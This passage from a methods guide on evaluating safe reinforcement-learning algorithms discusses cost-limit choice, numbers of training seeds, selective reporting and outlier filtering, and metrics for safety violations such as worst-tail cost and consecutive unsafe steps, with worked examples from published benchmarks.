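Spoor and colleagues found that the shape of the frontier varies by task. On the Circle task it is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond. On the Button task the slope is roughly constant. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, the frontier is steep up to about 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and then steep again. The usual limit of 25 is therefore close to a bend on two of these tasks, where a slightly different limit could test a method quite differently. A steep frontier means that tightening the cost limit gives up a lot of reward, not that the task is hard to learn.

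Almost all the experiment's results come from PPO, and preliminary runs with SAC, which reuses old experience, produced frontiers of a different shape. The experiment also tested the PID rule in only one configuration, with its response to the trend in cost switched off, so better settings might have given the rule more wins.

### Limits in published papers

Cost limits in published work vary widely. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) uses a limit of 18. Its method, SIM, trains the agent to imitate its own good episodes, which have high return and acceptable cost, and to avoid its bad ones. Hoang and colleagues ran six tasks and noted that earlier papers typically showed only the simplest, in which the Point robot drives to a goal. The list below gives examples and is not a survey. Its second column assumes episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 for each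 unsafe step.

| Limit | Unsafe steps allowed on average | Example | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Wagner and colleagues | Suits cases where any violation is a disaster. A Lagrangian multiplier can never fall. |
| 18 | 1.8% | Hoang and colleagues | Somewhat stricter than usual. Scores published at 25 are not directly comparable. |
| 25 | 2.5% | Ray and colleagues; Tomilin and colleagues | The convention, so earlier results are easy to find. It may not suit the task. |
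| 400 | 40% | Spoor and colleagues, speed tasks | Shows how methods behave under a loose limit. Few people would call the result safe. |

The same cost limit can be stricter on one task than on another. CRAX sets a limit of 25 per episode on every task, but episodes last 200 steps on the robot-arm task and 2,000 on Push, where a robot pushes a block. The limit therefore allows the arm ten times as much cost per step.

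The cost limit during training can also differ from the limit in the comparison. Hoang and colleagues started SIM from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 28, because the looser limit produced more high-reward episodes to imitate and more unsafe ones to avoid. SIM then had the highest return of the safe methods on all six tasks. Part of that advantage might come from starting with a looser limit and tightening it later. PPO-Lagrangian trained at 28 and then switched to 18 would be a useful baseline, since it would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the imitation.

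Researchers in offline safe RL, where an agent learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error, already routinely test several cost limits. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a suite of 38 datasets, and evaluated every method at three limits with three seeds. Later papers adopted the same procedure, including *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024).

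The DSRL tables divide each cost by its limit, average the results over the three limits, and count a method as safe if the average is below 1. Suppose a method's cost is 1.8 times the tightest limit, 0.7 times the middle one and 0.4 times the loosest. The average is 0.97, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeded the tightest limit by 80%. It is better to report the results for each limit separately.

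### Fixing the choice in advance

The best protection is to choose the tasks and cost limits before the main runs and write down the reasons. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends setting criteria for including datasets before a study begins, and notes that many studies don't report any. For safe RL, a criterion could be as simple as "all Point and Car tasks at the middle difficulty", but it should name the exact version of each task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared variants of the Hopper robot from standard suites and found that the choice of suite could drastically change how algorithms appear to perform, even though the robot is nominally the same.

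A team that can't run every task could draw a subset at random, which prevents it from picking tasks that suit its own method. But a random subset may be unrepresentative. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) measured how well rankings on part of a benchmark matched rankings on all of it, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical. Random subsets averaged 0.82, but some fell as low as 0.54. Tasks of medium difficulty preserved the ranking best. A subset someone else has published, such as Safety Gym's six tasks, is often a good compromise because the team didn't choose it.

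To choose cost limits, the team can first run plain PPO and a few fixed penalties on each task, with seeds that it won't use again, and sketch the frontier from the results. It then picks one limit on a steep stretch of the frontier and another on a flat one. Spoor and colleagues publish recommended limits for their eight tasks, for example 10 and 50 for Push, 15 and 40 for Goal, and 5 and 400 for three of the speed tasks. They don't recommend the usual limit of 25 for any of the eight.

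The preliminary runs also show whether a limit has any effect. On the easiest level of Height, the low-ceiling task in CRAX, plain PPO had a cost of 20, already under the limit of 25. This setting can still show needless caution. Five of the seven methods that take cost into account earned between 35% and 71% of PPO's return, although PPO was within the limit too. The setting would need a lower limit to show which method prevents harm.

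Testing a second limit usually means training again, so four tasks at two limits take as many runs as eight tasks at one. A reasonable compromise is to run six tasks at the usual limit and repeat two of them at another. If the paper claims that a method works under strict safety requirements, the second limit should be tight.

Researchers often discover what a method is good for only by trying it. Fixing everything in advance still lets them explore freely during development, as long as they then confirm the discovery on tasks they haven't used. A narrow choice of tasks is also fine when the claim is equally narrow and the paper includes every task the claim covers.

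### When it is fair to drop a task

When some tasks turn out to be uninformative, the paper should list every task the team attempted and give a reason for each one it dropped. The most common good reason is that no method learned anything on the task, which is why Tomilin and colleagues showed results for only three of their eight tasks when they trained agents from camera images. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* supports this kind of exclusion. The ranking of agents on a subset of the hardest tasks correlated at only 0.64 with the ranking on the full set, because tasks that every agent fails can't separate good agents from bad ones.

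However, this reason for dropping a task is much weaker if unconstrained PPO learns it. On the hardest level of Lift, PPO earned a return of 15.6 at a cost of 136, while every method that stayed within the cost limit earned almost nothing. The robot can learn to walk there, but none of the methods taught it to walk safely. This result can't rank the safety methods, but it is an important finding. Dropping the task would hide it, just as dropping the Doggo robot for its computing needs would have done in Safety Gym. It is sensible to leave the task out of the count of wins but keep its results in the paper.

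When every method fails a task, the training procedure may also be at fault. Tomilin and colleagues found that agents did better on the hardest levels of Height and Pathway if they trained on the easier levels first, with the same total number of steps. Researchers who report that no method learned a task should therefore specify how long the agents trained and what else they tried.

Dropping hard tasks also inflates averages. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed results for a method that selects useful variables from data. Leaving out the three datasets with the lowest accuracy, out of eight, raised the method's average accuracy by up to 8.66 percentage points. Researchers who drop a task after seeing the results should report the average with and without it.

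## Deciding how many training runs to do and which to report

Two runs of one method with the same task and settings can produce very different results. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds and report an average. If they do too few runs, or leave some out of the report, which method looks safest can depend on luck.

### Why identical settings give different results

A new seed changes the agent's starting network weights and its early actions. These small differences grow because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. A robot that happens to reach the goal early gets practice at reaching goals, while one that hits several hazards first may learn to stay still. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, point out that an agent with unlucky starting weights or early actions may settle into a poor strategy and never earn a high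 reward.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable on some hardware, but a repeatable result can still be due to luck. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, repeated six runs on a laptop processor and got identical networks each time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says exact repetition is often impractical on GPUs and advises researchers to plan for the variation instead.

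In the best-known demonstration, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on the HalfCheetah running task, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning a gap this large should almost never arise by chance between groups of runs of the same algorithm. At the time, five runs or fewer was normal.

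Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much larger difference between the groups than others. The main text does not explain how Henderson and colleagues chose their split. Their experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose that both methods' results have the same standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the typical distance between one run's result and the method's true average. The average of n runs then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

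The researchers then set two requirements:

- If the methods are equally good, the test should announce a difference only 5% of the time. The observed difference must therefore exceed z₁ = 1.96 of its standard deviations before they call it real.
- If the methods truly differ by Δ, the test should notice 80% of the time. For this, Δ has to lie a further z₂ = 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold.

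Together these give Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores run from 0 to 1 and had a σ of about 0.05. With z₁ + z₂ = 2.80, the top of the fraction is 2 × 7.85 × 0.0025, or about 0.0392, so

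- a difference of 0.05 needs 0.0392 / 0.0025, or 16 runs per method
- a difference of 0.03 needs 0.0392 / 0.0009, or 44 runs
- a difference of 0.02 needs 0.0392 / 0.0004, or about 99 runs.

The number of runs depends only on the ratio of σ to Δ, so the formula shortens to n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Halving the difference Δ therefore quadruples the number of runs. A safety comparison should calculate n separately for return and for cost and use the larger result, because a method's costs can vary widely between runs even when its returns do not.

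As Verma warns, σ has to be the spread between independent runs. The variation in a score during a single run and the uncertainty from testing an agent on only a few episodes are different quantities, and using either as σ gives a meaningless n.

The formula also shows that reducing σ reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights at lower precision happened to cut σ to about a third, and the number of runs needed fell from 56 to about 7. Testing each trained agent for longer can also help, but it reduces only the part of σ that comes from testing. To separate that part from the rest, Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without a memory to find a ball in a small maze, then tested each agent several times. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in the success rate required 3 runs per method, a gap of 10 points required 11, and a gap of 5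 points required 43. Testing each agent three times instead of once reduced the 43 runs only to 36, because most of the variation was between agents.

When each run was instead given a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had "acquired" the task, about three quarters of the variation came from the randomness of testing. Repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would have taken 93 runs per method. Safety papers use a similar verdict when they count how often a method met the cost limit. If the limit is 25 and the average cost is 24 or 26, a new set of test episodes may change the verdict, so the costs themselves are more informative than the count.

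Another way to reduce variation is to use the same seeds for both methods and compare the results pair by pair. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps only if a seed that is lucky for one method tends to be lucky for the other. Pairing does not seem to have helped in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. The two kinds of agent had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The published interval for the paired differences implies about the same standard deviation.

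### When a few runs collapse

The formula assumes that results cluster around their average in a bell curve, but many reinforcement learning results don't. Suppose that nine runs in ten get a return of 100 and the tenth fails to learn and gets 0. The true average is 90, which no run gets, and σ is 30. In 59% of experiments with five runs, all five get 100. The researchers then report an average that is too high and conclude that the method hardly varies. If they put that spread into the formula, it will seem that they have done more than enough runs.

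Clary and colleagues found such a pattern in an Atari game, where one algorithm's scores formed two clusters. Its average of 2,425 fell between them and was among the least common scores. Tomilin and colleagues saw the false reassurance when they trained every method in CRAX 20 times. On two of the eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval, the range that should contain the true average 95% of the time, was wider with 20 runs than with three. The first three runs had happened to agree, and a reader could not have known this from their interval.

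### The evidence on small numbers of runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, quantified the problem Henderson had demonstrated. They began with their own version of the demonstration, in which they ran the same program on HalfCheetah in two sets of five runs and compared the sets as if they were different algorithms. Two statistical tests agreed that one was better.

To measure how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, did so slightly more than 5% of the time. False differences are therefore a modest problem if researchers use the right test and report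 every comparison.

Missing a real difference is a bigger problem. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm over five runs each. The variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and a t-test showed no significant difference. The researchers calculated that a true difference of that size would be missed 51% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with ten. When they did ten runs, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, which is suitable when researchers know beforehand which variant should win. For an ordinary two-sided test, replacing 2σ² in the formula above with the sum of the two variances gives 12 runs.

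The weak point of all such calculations is σ, which researchers have to estimate from a pilot experiment. An estimate from five runs can easily be 40% too low, and Colas and colleagues show that the formula may then give 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about 10. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech recognition, acknowledges that the answers are rough. Using a spread estimated from six runs, it calculates that one measure of fairness needs 94 seeds, and it advises readers to take this as "more than anyone will train".

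### Averages over many tasks

Most papers compare methods over a set of tasks, which adds information but also introduces new sources of error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that limits the agent to two to three hours of play per game. Papers mostly used three or five runs per game and reported the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

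The medians varied so much that the data suggested the algorithm DER might be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. Medians from few runs were also biased. For the algorithm SPR, moving from five runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. A dependable median needs an estimated 50 to 100 runs.

Because few groups have the resources for that, they recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of the 260 scores. A single outlier has little effect on it, and researchers need far fewer runs to detect a given improvement with it than with the median.

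Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are much more pessimistic. They ran eight algorithms on fourteen small, classic tasks, repeating each combination about 334,000 times to estimate the true averages almost exactly. Then they simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, ranging from 10 to 1,000 runs. When every task counted equally, bootstrap intervals were reliable only with about 100 runs per algorithm and task. Even then, the intervals were 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

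CRAX seems to show the opposite. Tomilin and colleagues measured the half-width of the 95% interval, the "plus or minus" part, as a percentage of the average score. Across all tasks and methods, and both reward and cost, it fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. They concluded that further seeds help little on most tasks, and used ten for their main results.

### Why the recommendations differ so much

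Unlike the other group, Tomilin and colleagues asked when the estimate for one method stops improving quickly. In any experiment, the estimate improves quickly over the first few runs. With the usual t-interval, the half-width is 9.0 times the measured standard deviation at two runs, 2.5 times at three and 1.2 times at five, whatever the method or task. The flattening after five runs therefore does not show that the interval is narrow enough to rank methods.

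CRAX's half-width of 22% with five seeds implies a σ of 18% to 25% of the average, depending on how the interval was calculated. By the sample-size formula, to detect a 10% difference between two methods, a researcher would then need roughly 50 to 100 runs of each. Ten runs of each are enough to detect a 10% difference on CRAX's easiest tasks, where the half-width at ten seeds is about 5%. On the hardest tasks, where it is about 30%, the difference would have to be 50% or 60% for ten runs to detect it.

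Jordan and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, so they divided the permitted 5% error by 112, the number of combinations of algorithm and task. That correction roughly triples the number of runs needed. They also treated two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap, which takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference directly.

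Together, those two choices multiply the number of runs required by about six. The rest of the requirement arises because the best algorithms had similar scores, and detecting small gaps takes many runs.

A researcher who compares one new method with one rival and expects a large gap doesn't need thousands of runs. But five runs per method are almost certainly too few to support a ranking of eight methods.

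### Reporting only the best runs

Some researchers train many agents and report only the best few, a practice that Henderson and colleagues criticised in 2017. Reporting only the best runs favours erratic methods. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) gives the general result that if two methods have the same average, the one that varies more has the higher expected maximum.

Reporting only the best run is more misleading for safety, where the best run is the one with the lowest cost. Suppose two methods both have an average cost of 30, above the usual limit of 25, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 10. The best of five runs is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the best run costs about 27.7 for the steady method and 18.4 for the erratic one. If only those runs are reported, only the erratic method looks safe.

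Reporting the best run can be reasonable, because a company that trains robots in simulation can train five, test them and install only the best. This argument holds if the researchers select from the same number of runs for every method and then measure the chosen agent's safety cost on new test episodes. It fails for a robot that learns in the real world, where the four rejected runs will already have caused damage.

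Reporting each run's highest test score instead of its last has a similar effect, because agents improve and worsen during training. Agarwal and colleagues found that the apparent lead of CURL, one of the Atari algorithms, over DER came from a procedure of this kind. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

The highest score is partly due to luck in the test. Verma describes a version of a question-answering model that got 66.7% on a test of about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. Similarly, a safe RL paper that picks the version with the highest return among those under the cost limit will favour versions whose measured cost happened to be low. Choosing a version on one set of test episodes and reporting its results on another removes this bias. For example, Reveron-Fonseca chose each agent's best version on 32 mazes and scored it on 64 that no agent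 had seen.

### Removing outliers

The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a library whose default settings many papers use, presents results from five seeds. Its graphs show the return and cost of individual training episodes, after a filter has removed every point more than three standard deviations from the mean. The same page judges a method's stability partly by its "extremes", meaning its largest violations, which are the points such a filter is most likely to delete.

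Suppose, for example, that 99% of episodes have a cost of 24 and 1% have a cost of 224. The average is 26, so the method exceeds a limit of 25. The standard deviation is about 20, which puts the cut-off near 86. The filter therefore removes every episode with a cost of 224, the average falls to 24, and the method meets the limit.

If all bad episodes have the same cost and all good ones share a lower cost, a three-standard-deviation filter deletes every bad episode when they make up less than 10% of the total, and none when they make up more. The filter therefore hides failures only when they are rare. OmniSafe does not report how many points the filter removed, so readers can't tell how much it changed the graphs.

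The interquartile mean can do the same to whole runs. If 16 of 20 runs on one task have a cost of 15 and the other four have a cost of 100, the ordinary average is 32, well over the limit. The interquartile mean drops the five highest and five lowest costs and comes to 15, so it doesn't reflect the one run in five that produced a dangerous agent. If the measure pools several tasks, it can discard every run on the most dangerous task.

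The measure is still worth using for return. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to compare typical performance, where a few extreme scores are mostly a nuisance. They also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which would show the four failures. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean because it includes the worst runs, which they think makes it better for finding algorithms that work reliably.

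The ordinary mean is fairly clearly the right summary for cost, because the standard constraint limits expected cost and a trimmed mean estimates something else. Researchers can still add a trimmed mean to describe a typical run, provided that they report the ordinary mean, the worst run and the number of failed runs beside it. Estimating the probability of very rare violations needs separate methods.

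### Testing an explanation instead of a ranking

Because dependable rankings take so many runs, Jordan and colleagues propose that researchers rely less on rankings. They recommend controlled experiments that examine how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. In their example, an agent explores a small grid of four rooms, with a modest reward ten steps away and a larger one 17 steps away. They asked whether methods that encourage exploration improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it often visits.

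To find out, they compared the values the agent had learned for every square with the best possible values. Methods that started the agent in rarely visited squares improved its behaviour over much more of the grid, although no method came close to the optimum. The experiment used 100 runs per method, but the task was small enough that each run took little compute. For larger systems, they suggest saving the state of a single training run, switching the exploration method for a short time, measuring the effect, then returning to the saved state to try another method.

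Reveron-Fonseca's maze experiment shows why finding the cause of a result can be more useful than doing more runs. Agents with a memory beat those without one by 25 percentage points and led on 29 of 30 seeds, so thousands more runs would have confirmed their lead without revealing its cause. The obvious explanation was that they remembered what they had seen, but memory could also have helped them track time. This was useful because episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the elapsed time to a memoryless agent of the same size, the gap on new mazes shrank to 3.3 points.

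The approach would suit several disputes in safe RL, such as the one over why CPO did badly in Safety Gym.

Scientific testing does not establish which method to use. An engineer choosing between PPO-Lagrangian and P3O needs to know their likely costs, and an explanation of why one of them works does not provide that. The explanation may also hold only in the simple setting where the researchers tested it. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need repeated runs when an effect varies between runs. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea works outside the controlled experiment, but would base weaker claims on them.

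### Matching the number of runs to the claim

Researchers can choose the number of runs by finding the smallest difference they want to claim, measured in standard deviations, in the table. The last column is for comparing a method with ten baselines, so it divides the 5% error rate by ten, the correction for multiple comparisons that Colas and colleagues describe.

| Smallest difference claimed | Runs per method, one baseline | Runs per method, ten baselines |
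|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 7 |
| 1σ | 16 | 27 |
| 0.5σ | 63 | 107 |
| 0.2σ | 393 | 666 |

The smallest entries in the table are slightly too low, because the formula treats σ as known. With one baseline and a difference of 2σ, a t-test needs six runs instead of four. The estimate of σ should come from a pilot of 10 to 20 runs, or from published runs of the same method on the same task, and is best rounded up generously. If any pilot run collapses, the table no longer applies, and the share of runs that collapse should be reported as a separate result.

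A group that can do only five runs can still publish, but it should limit its claims to differences of about 2σ or more and describe anything smaller as undecided. It should also decide the number of runs in advance. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, because each new test is another opportunity for a difference to appear significant by chance.

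The paper should then account for every run the group started. With ten runs per method, a graph can show each run as a dot, with return on one axis and cost on the other. The group can also put the full results online, as Agarwal and colleagues urge. Reveron-Fonseca's procedure is a good model. A plan listed every run before its results existed, and a failed run stopped the sequence until someone restarted it by hand. Two runs stopped early, one because of a planned computer restart and one because memory ran low. Each started again with its original seed, and the partial results stayed on file.

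It is fair to repeat a run that was interrupted for reasons unrelated to the method. But a run that stops because the agent's calculations became numerically unstable is a failure of the method and belongs in the results, even if the program reports both as crashes.

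## Counting and reporting safety violations

Researchers have to reduce a training run's log of every unsafe step to a few numbers, and they usually report the trained policy's average cost per episode. Two methods with the same average can still differ in how often the robot does harm, how badly and for how long, so the choice of measure can change which method looks safer.

### The common measures

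In the table, C is the total cost of one episode and d is the cost limit.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final expected cost | average of C over test episodes of the trained policy | harm during training; differences between episodes |
| Cost above the limit | average of max(0, C − d) | harm within the limit; whether the excess comes from many mild episodes or a few bad ones |
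| Cost rate | total training cost ÷ training steps | when the harm happened and whether it came in bursts |
| Violating episodes | number of episodes with C > d | how far they went over |
| Largest violation | highest value of C − d | how often anything like it happens |
| Longest unsafe run | most unsafe steps in a row in one episode | how many shorter runs there were |

Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the violation rate as the share of steps with any cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines it as the share of training episodes that exceed the limit. If one episode in ten has 240 unsafe steps out of 1,000 and the rest have none, the violation rate is 2.4% by the textbook's definition and 10% by the paper's.

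The textbook also defines the maximum violation as the highest cost at any single step. That works when cost is a physical quantity, such as metres outside a lane. In Safety Gym a step costs either 0 or 1, so every method that ever touches a hazard has a maximum violation of 1. The textbook's expected cost is discounted, which suits training better than reporting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

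### Equal averages, unequal harm

A method can meet a safety limit on average and still cause a lot of harm. A run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, the run can include 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 unsafe steps without exceeding it. For a robot that takes 20 steps a second, that is about three and a half hours of unsafe behaviour in just under six days of training.

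The next table compares three invented runs of this length with the same limit.

| | Steady | Oscillating | Rare but severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | always 25 | half 0, half 50 | 90% 0, 10% 240 |
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Episodes over the limit | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Average cost above the limit | 0 | 12.5 | 21.5 |
| Largest violation | 0 | 25 | 215 |
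| Longest possible unsafe run | 25 steps | 50 steps | 240 steps |

All three runs count as safe by average cost. The steady and oscillating runs also have the same cost rate, although half of the oscillating run's episodes break the limit. The "rare but severe" run has the lowest average cost but by far the worst episodes. It looks better than the oscillating run by number of violating episodes, but worse by total cost above the limit.

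Adding up C − d without the "max" would hide the oscillation, because 5,000 episodes at +25 and 5,000 at −25 sum to zero. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "error cancellation" and separates violation totals that allow it from those that don't. The distinction affects theoretical guarantees as well as tables. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note that guarantees for efficient Lagrangian methods had covered only totals in which errors cancel. A method could satisfy such a guarantee and still be unsafe in every second episode. Their example is a vehicle that crashes into a wall and then drives overly safely in the next episode, which does not undo the crash. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they proved a guarantee without cancellation, in which the total violation grows more slowly than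 the number of episodes.

The result also depends on whether researchers take the excess over the limit before or after averaging. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) estimate the average cost of each successive policy, subtract the limit, and add up the positive results over training. If every policy in the "rare but severe" run had the same 90/10 split, the run would score zero on this measure, because each policy's average cost would be 24, which is below the limit. Taking the excess for each episode before averaging gives 21.5 per episode.

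The ADRC paper reports the share of violating episodes and the average excess in those episodes. Both figures are needed, because preventing mild violations raises the average excess. If ten episodes are 5 over the limit and ten are 100 over, the average excess is 52.5. Preventing the ten mild violations would raise it to 100.

### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the bad episodes directly. They tested each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. This is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes. They ran five standard methods on the task in which the Point robot drives to goals, with a limit of 25:

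| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only method whose average is within the limit, but it ranks fourth when the methods are compared on their worst episodes. The worst tenth of its episodes average 139, which contributes 13.9 to its overall average of 19, or 73% of the harm. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the worst tenth contribute 23%. Most of these results come from three training runs, so the small gaps mean little, but the contrast between CPO's average and its worst episodes is large.

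On some tasks, current methods may be unable to keep the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on navigation tasks with many hazards, and return fell to almost nothing while the worst episodes were still far from meeting the limit. On the two running tasks where ordinary training had left the most severe bad episodes, several methods met the requirement and kept a good return. The figure for the worst tenth is therefore worth reporting even where it would be unreasonable to use it as a pass mark.

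The calculation needs care when many episodes have zero cost. The textbook's formula averages every value at or above a chosen percentile. Suppose that 5 episodes in 100 have a cost of 240 and the rest have a cost of zero. The 90th percentile is then zero, so the formula averages all 100 episodes and gives 12. Averaging only the ten highest costs gives 120. The textbook introduces its formula for delays in computer systems, where exact ties are rare, but safety costs are often tied at zero.

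### The case for cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend cost rate for judging safety during training, though they call the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main argument is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a total, the rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They count costs below the limit too, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which is easy to compare with the limit.

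They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, even though it is clearly less desirable, and that a much longer run can "average away" early harm. Suppose an agent is unsafe on 20% of its first million steps and on 1% afterwards. After 10 million steps it has 290,000 unsafe steps and a cost rate of 0.029, which is over the limit of 25 per 1,000. After 100 million steps the rate has fallen to 0.012, which is within the limit, although the agent has done about four times as much harm.

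Swings in cost are common. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks when they used the ordinary Lagrangian method. They damped these swings with a form of the PID rule, which their paper introduced. On one task with the four-legged robot, this gave combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary method did not reach at any step size they tried. Much of this improvement might not have shown up in the cost rate, because damping a swing centred on the limit does not change the average. In OmniSafe's case study, a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian also had smaller extremes, even though the graphs leave out outliers.

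Whether to count all cost or only the excess depends on the kind of harm. If every contact scratches the robot, ten contacts do ten times the damage of one, and cost rate is the better measure. If damage begins only past a threshold, as with a motor that can shed only so much heat, the excess matters more. Both numbers come from the same log, so a paper can easily report both.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

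Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual measures treat scattered unsafe steps and one long violation alike. They argue that staying in a dangerous area for a long time does more harm than crossing its edge a few times. Brief crossings also help the agent learn more, because they show it where the boundary is.

Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), works as follows:

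1. Choose a part of the training run, such as the last third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. In each rollout, the group of episodes collected between updates, keep only the highest of these values.
4. Keep the rollouts with the highest values. The main results use the top 10%.
5. Average what remains.

If a rollout has three 50-step episodes whose longest unsafe runs are 0, 3 and 8 steps, its value is 8/50, or 0.16.

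Eckel and colleagues built a small task set, Circle2D, to test the measure. The highest reward lies at the centre of a circular unsafe region, and the best safe position is in a corridor cut into its far side. Harder levels add other notches where an agent can get stuck. The researchers ran five methods on four levels of Circle2D and on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds each. The table shows results for the hardest Circle2D level and for a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the Point robot moves in a circle. The WCSAC method constrains the worst part of the cost distribution instead of the average.

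| Task and method | Cost rate | EMCC, last third of training | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 (limit 5): CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D, level 3: WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D, level 3: TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.0 |
| Point Circle (limit 25): TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.58 | 75 |
| Point Circle: SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.21 | 182 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but in its worst late rollouts WCSAC spent about 25 consecutive steps out of 50 in the unsafe region, compared with 10 for CPO. On Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian has the highest cost rate of the five methods but the lowest EMCC in the last third.

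A low EMCC doesn't mean that the trained policy is safe. CPO's final policy exceeded the limit, while WCSAC's was almost never unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC on Circle2D because it learned to drive straight through the unsafe region. Its final cost was 9 in a 50-step episode, or 0.18 per step, which is close to its EMCC of 0.19. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

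The reversal on Point Circle is also less convincing because the rollouts differ in size. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode. If the episodes are independent, the top 10% of rollouts correspond to about the worst 0.5% of TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes, but the worst 10% of SAC-Lagrangian's. On Circle2D the bias disadvantages CPO, which collected ten episodes per rollout while WCSAC collected one, so CPO's lower score there is good evidence. Grouping the same number of episodes for every method would remove the bias.

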